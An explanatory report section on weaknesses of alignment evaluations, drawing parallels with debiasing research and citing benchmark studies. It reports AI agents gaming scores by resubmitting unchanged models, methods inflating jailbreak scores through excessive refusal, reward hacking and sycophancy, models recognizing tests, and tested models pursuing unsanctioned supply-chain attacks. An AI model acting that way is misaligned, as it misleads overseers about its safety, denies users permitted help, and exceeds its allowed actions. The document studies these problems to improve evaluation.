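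The held-out benchmarks also test a fairly narrow kind of generalization, because Chen's team chose ones that test the same mechanism with new material. For deception, both the search and the held-out test measured lying under pressure, not lying on instruction. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test was a separate part of a benchmark that the agents had optimized for.

All ten chosen methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the check on general ability because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

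In a separate experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model reached a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents optimized this score directly, so the 65% does not show how the model would perform on a measure they had not optimized.

### Safety scores that track something else

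Scores on a safety benchmark can also reflect qualities other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

Such a benchmark can still be useful despite the correlation. More capable models may really invent fewer facts, for instance, which helps users whatever the cause. But a higher score from a newer model isn't evidence that any alignment method worked. Comparing the same model before and after an intervention, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

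A method can still raise the score by making the model refuse more requests. When Chen's agents optimized a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, the methods that passed a check for excessive refusal closed 28.6% of the gap, while those that failed it closed 80.1%. In a longer search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.61, while the highest-scoring method overall reached 48.02 by making the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without the check, the agents would have selected a less helpful model and reported more than twice the improvement.

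### Five debiasing problems in alignment evaluations

The table marks a problem as "shown" if an experiment on an alignment method or tool found that the problem changed the result, and as "suggested" if the evidence is indirect.

| Problem in debiasing research | Status in alignment evaluations |
|---|---|
| Weak baselines | Suggested |
| Selection on the measured flaw | Shown |
| Few test settings | Shown |
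| Noisy worst cases | Suggested for small tests, untested for rare failures |
| Correcting one flaw at a time | Suggested |

Some baselines in these papers had much less tuning than the methods they were compared with. The best automated method beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed ideas. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. AuditBench has no scaffolded version of ordinary chat to compare with its scaffolded versions of text completion, user sampling and prefilling, so the gains might come largely from trying many varied inputs.

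One experiment, however, suggests that tuning a simple baseline will not always remove the gain from a more complex method. Chen's team reran the sycophancy search with the agents limited to plain supervised fine-tuning. After more than 150 attempts, the best method had closed 4.5% of the gap, or 6.0% in a version limited to public data, compared with 26.4% without restrictions. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a search over 50 settings had brought ordinary training almost level with group DRO. The sycophancy result covers only one model and one run per condition, and nobody tested the restricted methods on unseen benchmarks.

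The evidence on selection is much stronger. When a team of agents optimized only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. Three more teams each optimized a different jailbreak benchmark. Each improved on its own benchmark but had no appreciable average gain on the benchmarks it had not seen. Searches that used several benchmarks together did produce gains on held-out tests.

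Even then, a higher score did not always mean a better model. For deception, the top-ranked method had a Petri rating of 5.7, slightly worse than the 5.4 of a mid-ranked method (lower is better). For prompt injection, the top-ranked method did better, with 2.1 against 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they could not tell whether the benefit levels off.

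AuditBench is the clearest case of results that depend on the test setting, but the results of other interventions depend on it too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that fine-tune a flawed model on labels derived from the consistency of its own answers. Two of them reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. A researcher who tested only reward hacking would have recommended a method that usually increases sycophancy.

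Alignment interventions change rank between tasks, as debiasing methods do between datasets. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), two of three models hard-coded tests far less often after a new form of inoculation than after a rival form. On the divisor task, models trained with the new form agreed with wrong answers more often than those trained with the rival form. Both tasks come from the original inoculation paper.

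Noise on the weakest benchmark can matter because the overall score is a geometric mean, which depends heavily on the lowest value. Worst-group accuracy has the same problem. In the sycophancy search limited to supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 37.0% of the gap on one benchmark and 1.1% on another. If the 1.1% had been 2.2%, the overall score would have risen from 4.5% to 5.7%. The benchmarks average about 200 examples, so one or two answers could account for that change. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Of the 39 cases of cheating the researchers found, 26 were resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and one of those reached the top three.

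Rare failures are harder to test for. If a model behaves well in all 200 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 15,000 failures in a million conversations. None of these papers tests whether an intervention that reduces the rate of a common failure also reduces the rate of a rare and serious one.

Experiments on UrbanCars showed that correcting one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Inoculation prompting had a similar effect on the divisor task, where the training answers both praised the user and agreed with them. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but mostly either left its agreement with wrong answers as high as before or raised it.

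Chen's main searches could have missed such effects because they measured one failure at a time. The team therefore ran week-long searches on two larger models, scoring ten kinds of harm together. On the smaller of these models, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten scores, while 135 made the model more willing to help with harmful tasks. Several flaws can evidently be fixed at once when each has its own measure, but the experiment provides less evidence about flaws that nobody is measuring.

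### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an image classifier, a language model might behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an open-source agent that had identified the institute by name from inside an isolated test environment, despite initial countermeasures. If a newer model misbehaves less often in a test than an older one, the reason could be better behavior, recognition of the test, or both.

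Tests can still reveal problems when models recognize them as tests. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Tests can also be made more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts no tested model could reliably tell apart from real use. But a capable model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and AISI acknowledged in November 2025 that its method might not detect this.

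An alignment method could also improve a score by making a model better at recognizing tests. When searching on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased signs of test recognition in the model's answers. That check cannot detect a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

Alignment researchers test their methods in more varied ways than most early debiasing papers, which used only a few fixed datasets. Chen's team used several benchmarks for each failure, along with unseen benchmarks, open-ended audits and larger models, and AuditBench used four training recipes. But some of this variety is shallower than it looks. In AuditBench, Claude models wrote the training conversations and documents and also acted as the investigator. Chen's study used one Claude model as both auditor and judge, so a blind spot in that model would affect every audit.

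The remaining difference is how hard it is to get labels. Once someone suspects that a classifier relies on the background, marking land or water in a few hundred photographs is easy. Some alignment questions have no comparable set of correct labels. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, which would leave developers confident in a model that is not aligned.

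AuditBench avoids this difficulty by design because the judge knows which of the agent's ten guesses to count as correct. Someone auditing a real model would have the ten guesses but not the answer, and the model might have several flaws or none.
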